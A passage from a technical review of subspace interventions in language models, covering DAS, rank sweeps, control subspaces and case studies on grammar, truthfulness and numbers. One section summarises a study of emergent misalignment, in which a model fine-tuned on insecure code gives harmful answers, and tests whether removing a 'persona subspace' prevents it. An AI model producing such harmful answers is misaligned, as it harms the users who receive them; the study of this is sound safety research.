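Kean and Boix-Adsera find their retained subspaces by training an unconstrained matrix $V$ with $k$ columns and using a QR decomposition to make the columns orthonormal at every step. The decomposition amounts to scaling the first column to length one, subtracting from the second column its part along the first, scaling what is left to length one, and so on. This changes the columns but not the subspace they span. Training only $k$ columns also avoids a full $d \times d$ matrix. Two directions in a 4,096-dimensional state need 8,192 numbers, whereas a full rotation has 16.8 million entries.

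### Boundless DAS

In DAS the researcher sets $k$ before training. To be sure of finding the right value for a 1,024-dimensional state, the researcher would have to train once for every $k$ from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with a learned boundary in *Interpretability at Scale*. Their method, Boundless DAS, trains a rotation of the whole state together with a number $b$, and the first $b$ rotated coordinates are assigned to the variable.

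A rank is a whole number, and gradient descent needs something it can change in small steps. The boundary is therefore soft at first. Leaving out a similar factor for the lower end of the interval, rotated coordinate $i$ gets the weight

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(i-b)/\beta}}$$

and the patch sets it to $(1-m_i)$ times its base value plus $m_i$ times its source value. Wu and colleagues lower the temperature $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1 during training. With $b = 100$ and $\beta = 50$, coordinate 50 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 150 a weight of 0.27, so both take part in the patch. At $\beta = 0.1$, coordinate 99 has a weight of almost exactly 1 and coordinate 101 of almost exactly 0. For the evaluation, Wu and colleagues round all weights to 0 or 1, which makes the operation an ordinary subspace patch.

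Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on the task of saying whether a price lies within a stated range. In runs that produced a subspace, each variable took up 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 directions. In other runs the width shrank to zero, and they concluded that the state had no significant causal role there.

Boundless DAS removed the need for a separate run at every rank, but it learned several hundred directions for variables with only two values, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. For such a variable, the bound of $v-1$ would be a single direction. The paper's objective is cross-entropy alone, with no penalty for width. A learned width of 300 therefore shows that 300 directions are enough, but fewer, perhaps only three, might also have been enough.

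The full rotation also makes the method slow and memory-intensive. One alignment took about an hour and a half on an A100 data-centre GPU, partly because the matrix exponential requires several copies of the matrix in memory. Rotating ten token positions together would have required a matrix with 1.6 billion parameters, too large to train on that GPU. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues used small fixed ranks instead, and Tanyel and Ayvaz mostly used rank one.

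### Alternatives to cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has no target size for the effect. Take a pair with $z = -4$ in the base run and $z = +4$ in the source run, and suppose that "is" and "are" are the only possible next words. The table gives three losses for three results of the patch:

| $z$, patched run | cross-entropy | squared error to the total effect | divergence from the source run |
|---|---|---|---|
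| +0.4 | 0.51 | 12.96 | 0.132 |
| +4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| +8 | 0.0003 | 16 | 0.006 |

Cross-entropy is lowest in the last row, where the patch moves the answer further than the full source text does. Some researchers train on the logit difference itself, which can improve without limit.

The squared error is the squared difference between the patch's effect on $z$ and a target, the total effect, which is 8 for this pair. It grows when the patch's effect is either too small or too large. The two unpatched runs are enough to compute this target. At partial sites, Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained with the effect of the whole-state patch as the target.

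The divergence in the last column is the objective of CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe CDAS as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions of the patched run and the source run. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Bao and colleagues chose this objective because objectives that maximise a probability make steering prone to overfitting. In this example, overshooting increases the divergence far less than falling short does, because the probability of "are" is similar at $z = 4$ (98.2%) and $z = 8$ (99.97%).

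The choice of loss affects the measured effect. At the readout, from the same random starts, DAS with cross-entropy gave an effect far above the total effect on most tasks, while squared error and CDAS typically gave one close to it.

In this form, both alternatives use the source run's output as the target. This works for "author" and "authors", where the patch should produce the source run's answer, but not for some of the pairs that Wu and colleagues describe. In one pair, the question in the base text is whether $1.50 lies between $2.50 and $7.50, and the question in the source text is whether $9.50 lies between $3.50 and $8.50. Both answers are "No". But if the patch replaces the base run's value of "the price is above the lower bound" with the source run's value, the price counts as within both bounds and the answer should be "Yes". Cross-entropy can train the patch on this pair because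 the label comes from the causal model, whereas matching the source run would train the patch to keep the answer at "No".

### Rank and nesting

The methods also differ in what fixes the rank, and in whether the subspace at one rank contains the subspaces at lower ranks:

| method | what fixes the rank | nested? |
|---|---|---|
| difference of means | the number of values, at most $v-1$ directions | a single subspace, unless one ranks its directions |
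| PCA | the researcher, or a share of the variance | yes |
| linear probe | the number of classes, or the number of probes trained in turn | yes, if each new probe is trained after removing the earlier directions |
| state-label covariance | a share of the squared singular values | yes |
| DAS, with any of the losses | the researcher, before training | no |
| Boundless DAS | training, through the boundary | not between runs |

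When a run of Boundless DAS selects 300 coordinates, the final stage of training fits the rotation to all 300. Keeping only the first 50 of those can therefore work less well than training a subspace at rank 50.

Running DAS separately at each rank can find unrelated subspaces. Suppose that one direction carries a coarse version of the variable, and patching it gives the right answer on 60% of pairs. Two other directions, perpendicular to it, give the right answer on every pair when patched together, but on only 40% when patched singly. The best single direction is then perpendicular to the best plane. Going from rank one to rank two replaces the first direction, so the gain of 40 percentage points doesn't come from adding a second one. The same problem can arise with Kean and Boix-Adsera's minimal viable subspaces, because they search separately at each rank for the retained subspace that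 best preserves the model's original output. With PCA or the covariance method, the difference between two ranks does come from the added directions.

### Edits that write new values

All the subspace patches so far copy values that the model computed on another text. The helix experiments of Kantamneni and Tegmark already departed from this, since they wrote values from a fitted formula. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method from 2024, goes further and learns the values:

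$$h' = h + P\,(Wh + c - P^{\top}h)$$

Here $P$ has $k$ perpendicular unit columns as before, $W$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, and $c$ is a list of $k$ numbers. The edit replaces the current values along the $k$ directions, $P^{\top}h$, with $Wh + c$. It needs no source run. Training adjusts $P$, $W$ and $c$ until the model gives the desired answers on a task.

If $W$ is zero, the edit writes the same $k$ numbers for every text. Otherwise, the edit can use $W$ to read a variable from any part of the state and write it into directions that did not represent it before. A successful rank-four LoReFT edit therefore shows that writing to four directions is enough to control the behaviour, but the model may not have used those directions for the variable before the edit.

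## How is a rank sweep run, and which controls does it need?

With most of the methods above, the researcher chooses the rank, so a single fit can't show how many directions a variable needs. In a rank sweep, the researcher fits subspaces at several ranks, patches each one, and compares the effects with each other and with the effect of replacing the whole state at the same site.

### The steps

1. Build pairs of texts that differ in the variable and in as little else as possible, like the "author" and "authors" sentences. Before fitting anything, set aside some of the nouns and some of the sentence templates for testing.
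2. Run whole-state patches at each candidate layer and position, and choose a site where they have a large effect.
3. Fix a grid of ranks, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.
4. At each rank, fit $P$ from several random starts (seeds).
5. Measure recovery on pairs with new nouns, and separately on pairs with new templates.
6. Plot recovery against rank. Add a horizontal line for the whole-state patch on the same test pairs, and a curve for each control subspace.

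The choice of site matters because if whole-state recovery there is only 0.05, the differences between ranks would be smaller than the noise.

It helps to space the tested ranks closely at the low end and to include $v-1$, the limit for a variable with $v$ values. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 32 when searching for the directions that represent whether an answer is correct.

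A rank sweep needs several seeds because the search can end in different places. If one seed reaches a recovery of 0.74 and another only 0.20, the best seed shows what the rank can achieve, and the spread shows how unreliable the search is. Loss estimates also vary within a single run. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that estimates at neighbouring steps late in training could differ by a factor of ten, so they took the median of the last five logged values for each seed and then averaged the medians over seeds.

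They trained on 11 templates for short arguments and tested on three kinds of held-out data, with 256 arguments in each set. The first set had new content in the same 11 templates. The second used three templates that were not used in the search, such as "Whenever the cube is little, it is yellow". The third replaced the content words with pronounceable nonwords, so that the model couldn't rely on how plausible the sentences were.

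Related texts also have to stay on the same side of the split. Cho and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark that lists correct and incorrect answers to each question, and kept all the answers to a question together. Otherwise a subspace could score well because it was fitted to the same questions in training.

### Sufficient rank

Suppose a sweep gives these recoveries on held-out pairs, at a site where the whole-state patch recovers 0.80 (the numbers are invented):

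| rank | recovery | share of the whole-state effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 92.5% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 99% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 100% |

The sufficient rank is the smallest tested rank at which some subspace reaches a stated level of recovery. If $R_k$ is the best recovery at rank $k$, $R_{\text{whole}}$ is the recovery of the whole-state patch, and $\rho$ is the threshold, then

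$$\hat{k}(\rho) = \min\{\,k \text{ in the grid} : R_k \ge \rho \, R_{\text{whole}}\,\}$$

At a 90% threshold, a subspace has to recover $0.9 \cdot 0.80 = 0.72$, and the sufficient rank is 4. The sufficient rank is 8 at 95% and 2 at 50%, so a statement like "the variable needs four directions" is incomplete without the threshold.

It also needs to include what the 90% is measured against. If that were the full output gap between the base and source runs, a subspace patch would have to recover 0.90 of the gap, and even patching the whole state recovers less than that. The variable would then seem to need more than 16 directions, even though the choice of site is what limits recovery.

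This problem doesn't arise in retention experiments, because retaining all $d$ directions leaves the model unchanged. Kean and Boix-Adsera accordingly measure recovery against the intact model:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the subspace} - \text{chance}}{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

With two possible answers and an intact accuracy of 0.97, a retained subspace that gives 0.96 has a recovery of $0.46/0.47 = 0.98$.

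Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report effects as a share of full replacement in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They studied TabPFN 2.5, a non-language transformer that reads example rows of a table and predicts one column for new rows. They copied states from a run on one dataset into a run on another. Replacing all 192 directions closed only 58–94% of the gap between the two runs' predictions, depending on the datasets, because the model's last step rescales its output with statistics of the original dataset. They therefore divided the effect of each subspace by the effect of full replacement for the same pair of datasets. Halfway through the model, the 64 directions of greatest variance had 85–95% of the full effect in every pair but one, where they had 59%. In the pair where full replacement closed only 58% of the gap, these directions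 had 85% of the full effect, which is about 49% of the gap ($0.85 \cdot 0.58$).

### Why the result is an upper bound

In the invented sweep, rank 4 passes the 90% threshold and rank 2 fails. The pass shows that a sufficient subspace of rank 4 exists, so the true minimum is at most 4. It could be 3, which the researcher didn't test, or it could be 2 or 1 if the search missed a better subspace at that rank. For this reason Kean and Boix-Adsera call their smallest sufficient rank an upper bound on the true minimum. Where no fitted subspace reaches the threshold, they report that they found none within the tested ranks.

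Noise can push the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the true recovery at rank 3 is 0.70, just below the threshold of 0.72, and is measured on the test set with a standard error of 0.03. If five seeds give equally good fits with independent errors, the best measured recovery will average about 0.735, which is 1.16 standard errors too high, so rank 3 appears to pass. Choosing the seed on one set of pairs and measuring its recovery on another removes this bias.

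Cho and colleagues checked their probes for this kind of bias by choosing the layer and the number of dimensions on inner subsets of the data and measuring the score on outer ones. For the two models they report, the score differed from the simpler procedure's by 0.005 and 0.026.

### Random subspaces

A common control is to patch a random subspace of the same rank. It is a weak control, because a random subspace contains very little of the difference between the two runs. Averaged over all orientations,

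$$\mathbb{E}\big[PP^{\top}\big] = \frac{k}{d}\,I, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b)\rVert^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\lVert h_s - h_b\rVert^2$$

Patching a random subspace of rank $k$ in a stream of width $d$ captures, on average, $k/d$ of the squared difference between the two runs. The squared differences along $d$ perpendicular directions add up to the total, and with a random orientation each direction has the same expected share. At rank 4 in a stream of width 4,096, the patch captures about 0.1% of the squared difference and moves the state by about 3% of the distance between the runs.

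If the logit difference changes roughly in proportion to the state, the average effect of the random patch is also $k/d$ of the whole-state effect. In the invented sweep, this would be a recovery of 0.0008 at rank 4, against 0.74 for the fitted subspace. But a subspace that captured a few per cent of the change would easily beat 0.0008, even if it had nothing to do with grammatical number. The random control therefore rules out that overwriting just any four directions has the effect, but many other subspaces could still do as well as the fitted one.

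Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to give harmful answers to many kinds of questions after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for its source in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The main directions in which the model's internal states differed between the two prompts formed a "persona subspace".

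Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing this subspace from the residual stream at every step. The share of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers gave 27.5%. The random control thus had 0.7% of the effect, and its confidence interval, 92–107% of the unedited misalignment rate, is consistent with no effect.

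Nadaf points out that this control matches the rank, layers and operation, but not the share of the residual stream removed, and that the study ran no control matched on that share. Nadaf's subspaces have four directions for a single subject area and eight for the core shared by several areas, in a stream of width 5,120. Random subspaces of those sizes contain, on average, 0.08% and 0.16% of the state's squared length. Removing so little would probably leave most behaviours intact. The control was also a single random draw, so its confidence interval covers variation between prompts but not between subspaces.

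The result therefore leaves open whether removing some other heavily used subspace would also have prevented the misalignment. The removal might have worked by damaging the model's role as an assistant, because the persona subspace overlaps with a direction that other researchers had linked to that role (mean cosine 0.565). Nadaf repeated the experiment with a persona subspace made perpendicular to the assistant direction, and the misalignment rate was again 0.0%. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf concludes that the experiment cannot distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent a bad character at all.

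### Stronger controls

A subspace fitted to another concept with the same method and rank is a stricter control because, like the subspace being tested, it lies among the directions in which the model's states vary. For grammatical number, the control could be the subspace for tense at the same position.

Some of Nadaf's measurements show how a random baseline can make a result look more impressive than it is. The persona subspaces from four subject areas overlapped with each other by 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.00078, so the measured overlap was 657 times the baseline. But subspaces that Nadaf built in the same way for writing style overlapped across subject areas by 0.801, about 1,000 times the baseline, so the figure of 657 is no evidence that persona is special. Comparing the concepts with each other was more informative. The shared persona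 core overlapped with the style core by only 0.182, and with the topic core by 0.097.

Another comparison is to remove one subspace and measure the effect on several tasks. Kean and Boix-Adsera removed their logic directions and tested performance on arguments, factual questions, word recall and multiplication. If removal damages performance on every task, the subspace is important to the model but not specific to the variable.

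Another option is a control subspace that captures the same share $s$ of the squared difference between base and source as the fitted subspace does. Any subspace patch moves the state a fraction $s$ of the way from base to source and adds a step perpendicular to that line. In the three-number example with $h_s - h_b = (5, 0, 2)$, the patch along $p_1$ was $(1.8,\ 2.4,\ 0)$, and $s = 9/29 = 0.31$. So the patch consists of 31% of the difference, $(1.55,\ 0,\ 0.62)$, and a perpendicular step of $(0.25,\ 2.4,\ -0.62)$.

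A norm-matched control keeps $s$ and randomises the sideways step. For a single direction, it is

$$q = \sqrt{s}\;\hat{\delta} + \sqrt{1-s}\;r$$

where $\hat{\delta}$ is the difference between the runs scaled to length one and $r$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. Over many pairs, a researcher can match the average captured share instead. If the output again responds in proportion, the sideways steps cancel on average, and the control has a share $s$ of the whole-state effect. This gives a much stricter baseline than $k/d$. A direction that captures 31% of the change and has 31% of the whole-state effect is no better than an arbitrary direction that captures as much.

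Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a control that goes part of the way. Qwen3-8B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering and a mode in which it answers directly. Reinforcement learning in the direct mode raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 0.189 to 0.411. To test whether the gain came from reviving the reasoning mode, they took the eight directions at each layer that best separated the two modes in the original model. While the trained model was answering, they overwrote its values along these directions with those of the original model reading the same tokens. They did the same with eight principal components and with eight random directions:

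| patched directions | accuracy | share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.411 | – |
| separating the two modes | 0.244 | 75% |
| principal components | 0.361 | 22% |
| random | 0.417 | −3% |

The principal components removed 22% of the gain, although Zhu and colleagues hadn't chosen them for their relation to reasoning. With only the random control, the full 75% would have looked specific to the reasoning mode. But the principal components are not a norm-matched control, because they are the directions in which the original model's states vary most from token to token, and the two models may not differ much along them. Zhu and colleagues say that the components control only for variance.

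The small test set also limits what these percentages can show. Each accuracy comes from 180 answers, and the whole gain is 40 answers, so the −3% is one additional correct answer. If the answers were independent, the ten-answer difference between the principal components and the random directions would be about one standard error, and the 21-answer difference between the reasoning directions and the principal components would be about 2.4 standard errors. The second comparison is also more trustworthy because Zhu and colleagues chose it, the number of directions, and the layers before they saw any results on the test problems.

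Shuffled labels test the fitting procedure. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels of the training texts, repeats the fit with the same settings, and measures the result on held-out pairs with their true labels. With a difference of means, the shuffled direction tends to lie where the states vary most. If nearly all the variation were spread evenly over ten directions, the shuffled direction would capture about a tenth of a typical difference between two unrelated texts, compared with 1/4,096 for a random direction. With DAS, the researcher shuffles the counterfactual answers. If the search still fits the training pairs well, the rank is high enough for it to memorise the shuffled answers, so the training score at that rank is weak evidence that the subspace carries the concept.

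None of these controls tests whether the directions outside the subspace could have the same effect. A researcher has to patch those directions (the subspace's complement) to test that.

### Common failures

A few tokens with huge activations can largely determine the principal components. Language models often have such activations at the first token, which many attention heads attend to when little else is relevant (an "attention sink"). In Qwen3-8B, Kean and Boix-Adsera found that a single coordinate accounted for 99.98% of the residual stream's variance from layer 6 onwards. First tokens made up only 1.2% of positions but contributed more than half of the combined squared size of this coordinate and a second large one.

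This coordinate also disrupted their gradient search. At layers 6 to 14, the loss got stuck near 0.69 at every rank they tested. This is $\ln 2$, the divergence between a confident answer and an even split between two options. When they fixed the two large coordinates as part of the subspace, counting them towards the rank, and searched only for the remaining directions, the loss at layer 6 fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034. Without this step, the sweep would have made every tested rank look insufficient at those layers. Gemma-4-12B has no comparable coordinate and didn't need the correction.

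Zhu and colleagues had the same problem with their reasoning directions. At first, a single outlier token determined the leading direction, which accounted for 99.8% of the total squared difference between the modes. They then dropped the first four tokens of each response and scaled every difference vector to length one before computing the directions. Checking which tokens contribute to a leading component before patching it can reveal this problem.

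High-rank interventions are prone to overfitting. A subspace of rank $k$ has $k(d-k)$ free parameters. At width 4,096, that is 4,095 at rank 1 and about 130,000 at rank 32, while the training set may contain only a few hundred pairs. Cho and colleagues ran a DAS sweep on five models released between 2019 and 2024. They report that the score peaked at one to five directions, and that in four of the models it declined at rank 32. Their probes showed a similar decline, which they attribute to using part of a fixed set of labelled examples to fit directions that carry no information about correctness.

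A decline of this kind is unlikely to be a property of the model alone. If later layers ignore enough directions in the state, adding those directions to the best five-dimensional subspace gives a 32-dimensional one that works equally well. A search that finds a worse 32-dimensional subspace has either overfitted or failed to converge. Plotting the training and held-out scores together distinguishes the two, because with overfitting only the held-out score falls. The peak also depends on the number of training pairs, so it may move to a higher rank with more data.

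The rank with the highest score can be larger than the sufficient rank. In Cho and colleagues' probe sweep on Qwen2.5-14B, where chance is 0.5, the score was 0.927 with one dimension and peaked at 0.951 with two. One dimension therefore achieved 95% of the peak score's gain over chance, so the sufficient rank would be one with a 90% threshold.

Interchange accuracy can hide differences between ranks because it depends only on which answer scores higher. If every pair in the invented sweep went from −4 to +4 in the same way, accuracy would be 0% at rank 1 and 100% from rank 2 upwards. Scoring the sweep by accuracy would therefore give a sufficient rank of 2 instead of 4.

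Control tasks can have the opposite problem, where the intact model scores so close to chance that an intervention can barely lower its score. Qwen3-8B scored 0.540 on a set of pattern-completion puzzles where guessing gives 0.5, so Kean and Boix-Adsera treat its result on that task as uninterpretable. A high score can also mislead if the task has a shortcut. In the first version of their multi-step deduction task, a model could get every answer right by checking whether the word in the question appeared in the premises. Qwen3-8B scored 0.998 on that version and 0.736 after they removed the shortcut.

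## How many directions have different variables needed?

Most of the studies below fix the rank in advance, often at one, and several have no whole-state patch to compare with. A study that tests only rank one can show whether one direction was enough, but not how many would have been enough if it wasn't.

### Grammatical features

A variable with two values needs only one direction as long as changing it shifts the state in the same way in every text. Researchers who study grammar often rely on this and train DAS at rank one only. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested how well such a direction works on new sentences. One of their pairs is:

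- The man knows who the teacher liked ⇒ .
- The man knows that the teacher liked ⇒ her

In the first sentence, "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end after the verb. In the second, the verb still needs an object. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. The two-valued variable is whether the sentence contains a filler.

Kumon and Yanaka used seven constructions with such a filler, including questions and relative clauses. Most of their results are for Pythia 1B, a 2023 model with a width of 2,048. They trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh, once with words from the training vocabulary and once with entirely new words in a new sentence template. They did this for the residual stream and for the outputs of attention layers, feed-forward networks and single attention heads. At each site they compared intervening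 on the direction with replacing the whole vector.

The learned direction failed to generalise to the new vocabulary, while replacing the whole vector gave a consistent pattern of effects on both test sets. These sites therefore also held the information for the new sentences, but the direction did not capture it. Training may have overfitted the direction to the training words. A single direction in this model has 2,047 free parameters, and training consisted of 100 steps with four examples each. (Other learning rates and numbers of steps gave largely the same trends.) Alternatively, a filler may shift the state differently for different words and templates, so that no single direction works for all of them. Training on both vocabularies together at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and testing on a third, would help to separate the two explanations. If rank 1 then succeeded, overfitting would be the more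 likely cause.

On familiar vocabulary, patching the direction at the output of a whole attention layer also had less effect than replacing the entire output, mostly in the early and middle layers. The gap was smaller at single heads. The size of the gap is hard to compare with other studies because the score is the average of $z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}}$, the numerator of recovery without the denominator. A score of 3 could therefore be nearly all of the total effect in one construction and half of it in another.

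Some variables that look two-valued may be several variables inside the model. Kumon and Yanaka also studied the word "any", which needs a suitable context, such as a question or a sentence that starts with "No student". The same few attention heads in layers 7 and 9 had large effects across the filler constructions, but for "any", the layers and heads with the largest effects differed between kinds of context. A direction trained at one site for one kind of context may therefore not work in others.

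### Truthfulness

Whether an answer is correct is another two-valued variable, and Cho and colleagues tested it at ranks from 1 to 32. Their score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. These are the results of their DAS sweep on TruthfulQA:

| model | rank 1 | best score (rank) | rank 32 |
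|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (2 and 3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude from the peaks that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. But rank one is within 0.011 of the best score in every model. Its gain over chance is 96% of the best gain in GPT-2 and at least 98% in the other four models, so the sufficient rank is one at a threshold of 90% or 95%. GPT-2's peak at rank five could well be noise. Its scores at ranks two and three (0.742 and 0.741) are lower than at rank one, even though a two-dimensional subspace can always include the best single direction. Cho and colleagues also used only one random seed for DAS.

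They also use two other causal methods, steering and erasure, and argue that only DAS puts a limit on the number of directions. They are right about erasure. For a two-valued variable, removing a single direction is enough to defeat linear classifiers, however the model represents the variable. The example with singular and plural nouns shows why. Its invented singular states were $(-2, -3)$ and $(0, 3)$, and its plural states were $(0, -3)$ and $(2, 3)$.

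| direction | AUC if only this direction is kept | AUC if this direction is removed |
|---|---|---|
| difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| linear probe, (0.95, −0.32) | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Removing the first coordinate leaves the values −3 and 3 for both singular and plural, so nothing distinguishes them. Removing the probe's direction leaves −3.5 and 2.8 for singular and −2.8 and 3.5 for plural, which still differ on average. The difference of means is therefore the better direction to remove, even though the probe's direction is better for reading the variable.

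The same thing happens in real models. In Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues lowered the AUC from 0.908 to 0.505 by removing one direction that they had optimised for this purpose. When they instead repeatedly trained a new probe on what was left and removed its direction, the AUC was still 0.75 after 32 rounds. Counting directions by removal would thus give either 1 or more than 32 for the same variable in the same model, depending on the method.

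The table also explains why DAS scored higher with one direction than the other sweep in the same paper did. That sweep used partial least squares, which picks directions by their covariance with the labels, so its first direction is the difference of means. In Qwen2-7B it scored 0.828 with one direction and 0.896 with five, whereas DAS reached 0.909 with one. In the invented example, the difference of means alone gives 0.875. Adding the second coordinate raises this to 1, even though that coordinate carries no information about number, because the classifier can use it to subtract the influence of the topic. A score that rises with the rank therefore doesn't imply that the added directions carry the variable. The peak isn't stable either. In a second run of the partial least squares sweep with a simpler procedure, the peak for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA was at 12 directions instead of five.

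The claim that DAS limits the causal rank has a more serious problem. Cho and colleagues ran DAS on stored states. They swapped $k$ coordinates between the state for a correct answer and the state for an incorrect one, and trained the subspace so that this would flip the prediction of a classifier. The language model never processed the patched states. If the classifier is linear with weights $w$, as most of the probes in the paper are, then patching along $w$ gives

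$$w^{\top}h_{\text{patched}} = w^{\top}h_b + w^{\top}\frac{ww^{\top}}{\lVert w\rVert^2}(h_s - h_b) = w^{\top}h_s$$

The classifier's score becomes equal to its score for the source state, so in this case one direction is enough for any variable and any model. The sweep bounds how many directions a classifier needs, but the model's later layers may use more directions or different ones.

In a steering experiment, Cho and colleagues added multiples of a probe's direction to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B at layer 20 while the model answered 617 questions. Across the range of multiples, the share of wrong answers changed from 61% to 52%. Adding a random direction, or one perpendicular to the probe's, changed it by less than one percentage point. An effect of nine points in this model therefore needs at most one direction. In five other models, the effect was between 2.8 and 10 points. The experiment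 does not show whether changing the whole state would have a much larger effect.

A single direction also has a limited range. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another collection of correct and incorrect answers, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and the two directions had a cosine of only 0.08. Correctness then behaves like the variable that moves the state differently in different contexts, where the limit rises from $v-1$ to $c(v-1)$ directions. But part of the signal is shared. When Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets together and tested on another one, the average score of their five instruction-tuned models rose from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91. (They left HaluEval out of this average.)

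### Quantities

The number-comparison task of Hindupur and colleagues involves two quantities and a two-valued answer: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct takes two two-digit numbers and outputs the larger one. The model processes numbers digit by digit, so Hindupur and colleagues patched at a number's last digit, the first position where the model has processed the whole number.

In one of their pairs, the source numbers are 71 and 89 and the base numbers are 71 and 52. The source answer is 89, from the second position, and the base answer is 71. Since the states encode the position of the larger number, a successful patch makes the model answer 52, the second base number.

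They found one direction for each number at each stage of the computation. At the first number in layer 13, they used DAS to find a direction $u$ whose coordinate rises with the size of the number. In layer 14, an attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where it arrives along a different direction, $v_1$. The second number is already there, along $v_2$, which is the leading principal component of the states. With a cosine of −0.08, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular. The table gives interchange accuracy on 400 held-out pairs, scored by the first digit of the answer:

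| site | patch | first number changed | second number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| first number, layer 13 | $u$ | 0.940 | – |
| | whole state | 0.072 | – |
| second number, layer 13 | $v_2$ | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| | whole state | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| second number, layer 14 | plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| | whole state | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| second number, layer 15 | answer direction | 1.000 | 0.655 |

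In layer 14, two of the 3,584 directions achieve 98% and 96% of the accuracy of the whole state. Hindupur and colleagues found $v_1$ and $v_2$ separately and never trained a rank-two subspace, which might do better. In layer 13, patching at the second number has no effect when only the first number differs, because the head has not yet copied the first number to that position.

The ranking of the patches changes with the scoring rule. If the model has to get both digits right, the plane still scores 0.940 when the second number changes, but the whole state drops from 0.985 to 0.115. In the example above, the whole-state patch gives the answer 59, which combines the first digit of 52 with the last digit of 89. The state at a number's last digit also contains the digit itself, so the whole-state patch copies that too. The plane transfers the size of the number without changing the digit.

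The gap is much larger in the first two rows of the table. The patch along $u$ and the whole-state patch both set the state's coordinate along $u$ to the same value, so the other 3,583 directions of the source state must have counteracted the effect. Hindupur and colleagues therefore treat the whole-state patch as a reference rather than an upper bound.

The number of directions needed for "a number" depends on what the model has to do with it. Although the numbers lie on a curve, comparing them requires only their order, which a single coordinate that rises with the number can capture. For addition, where the last digit matters as much as the size, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for GPT-J spanned eight directions.

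Hindupur and colleagues had two difficulties with DAS. First, a direction trained on 16 pairs reached an accuracy of 1.000 on those pairs but only 0.688 on held-out ones, so they used 128 pairs. With the larger set, a second random start gave nearly the same $u$ (cosine 0.99). For three-digit numbers, the two runs agreed less well, with a cosine of 0.82 and accuracies of 0.86 and 0.80. Second, the direction that DAS found at the second number in layer 13 partly encoded which number was larger instead of the second number itself, so they used a principal component for $v_2$. DAS finds a direction that changes the answer, and that direction may encode a different variable from the one the researcher has in mind.

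By layer 15, the model has converted the two quantities into a two-valued result. Twelve neurons in the feed-forward networks of layers 14 and 15 do much of this conversion, and when Hindupur and colleagues froze them, patching the plane had much less effect. In layer 15, they found a single direction that represents which number is larger. They trained it on pairs in which the first number changes, and it was right every time on those pairs. It was right only 65.5% of the time on pairs in which the second number changes, so one direction did not fully capture the result for both kinds of pair.

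In another test, the model received three numbers, so the position of the largest had $v=3$ possible values and $v-1$ was two. At the last token in layer 20, patching the top two principal components had the same effect on the logit difference as patching the whole state. Patching the whole state had only a partial effect, with a mean recovery of 0.55.

### Roles and references

A model reading a text about several people has to keep track of who is who. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with short texts about two people.

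In one of these texts, the first sentence mentions a technician's bad day and refers to the technician as "they". The second is about a well-rested customer and uses "she". The third returns to the technician, and the model has to fill in a missing pronoun.

The right pronoun is "they", which a model could get by linking the technician to the pronoun the text used for them (binding). It would instead write "she" if it repeated the most recent pronoun, or "he" if it followed the stereotype that technicians are men. Each of these three rules picks one of three pronouns, so two directions would be enough for each rule if the shifts were the same in every text.

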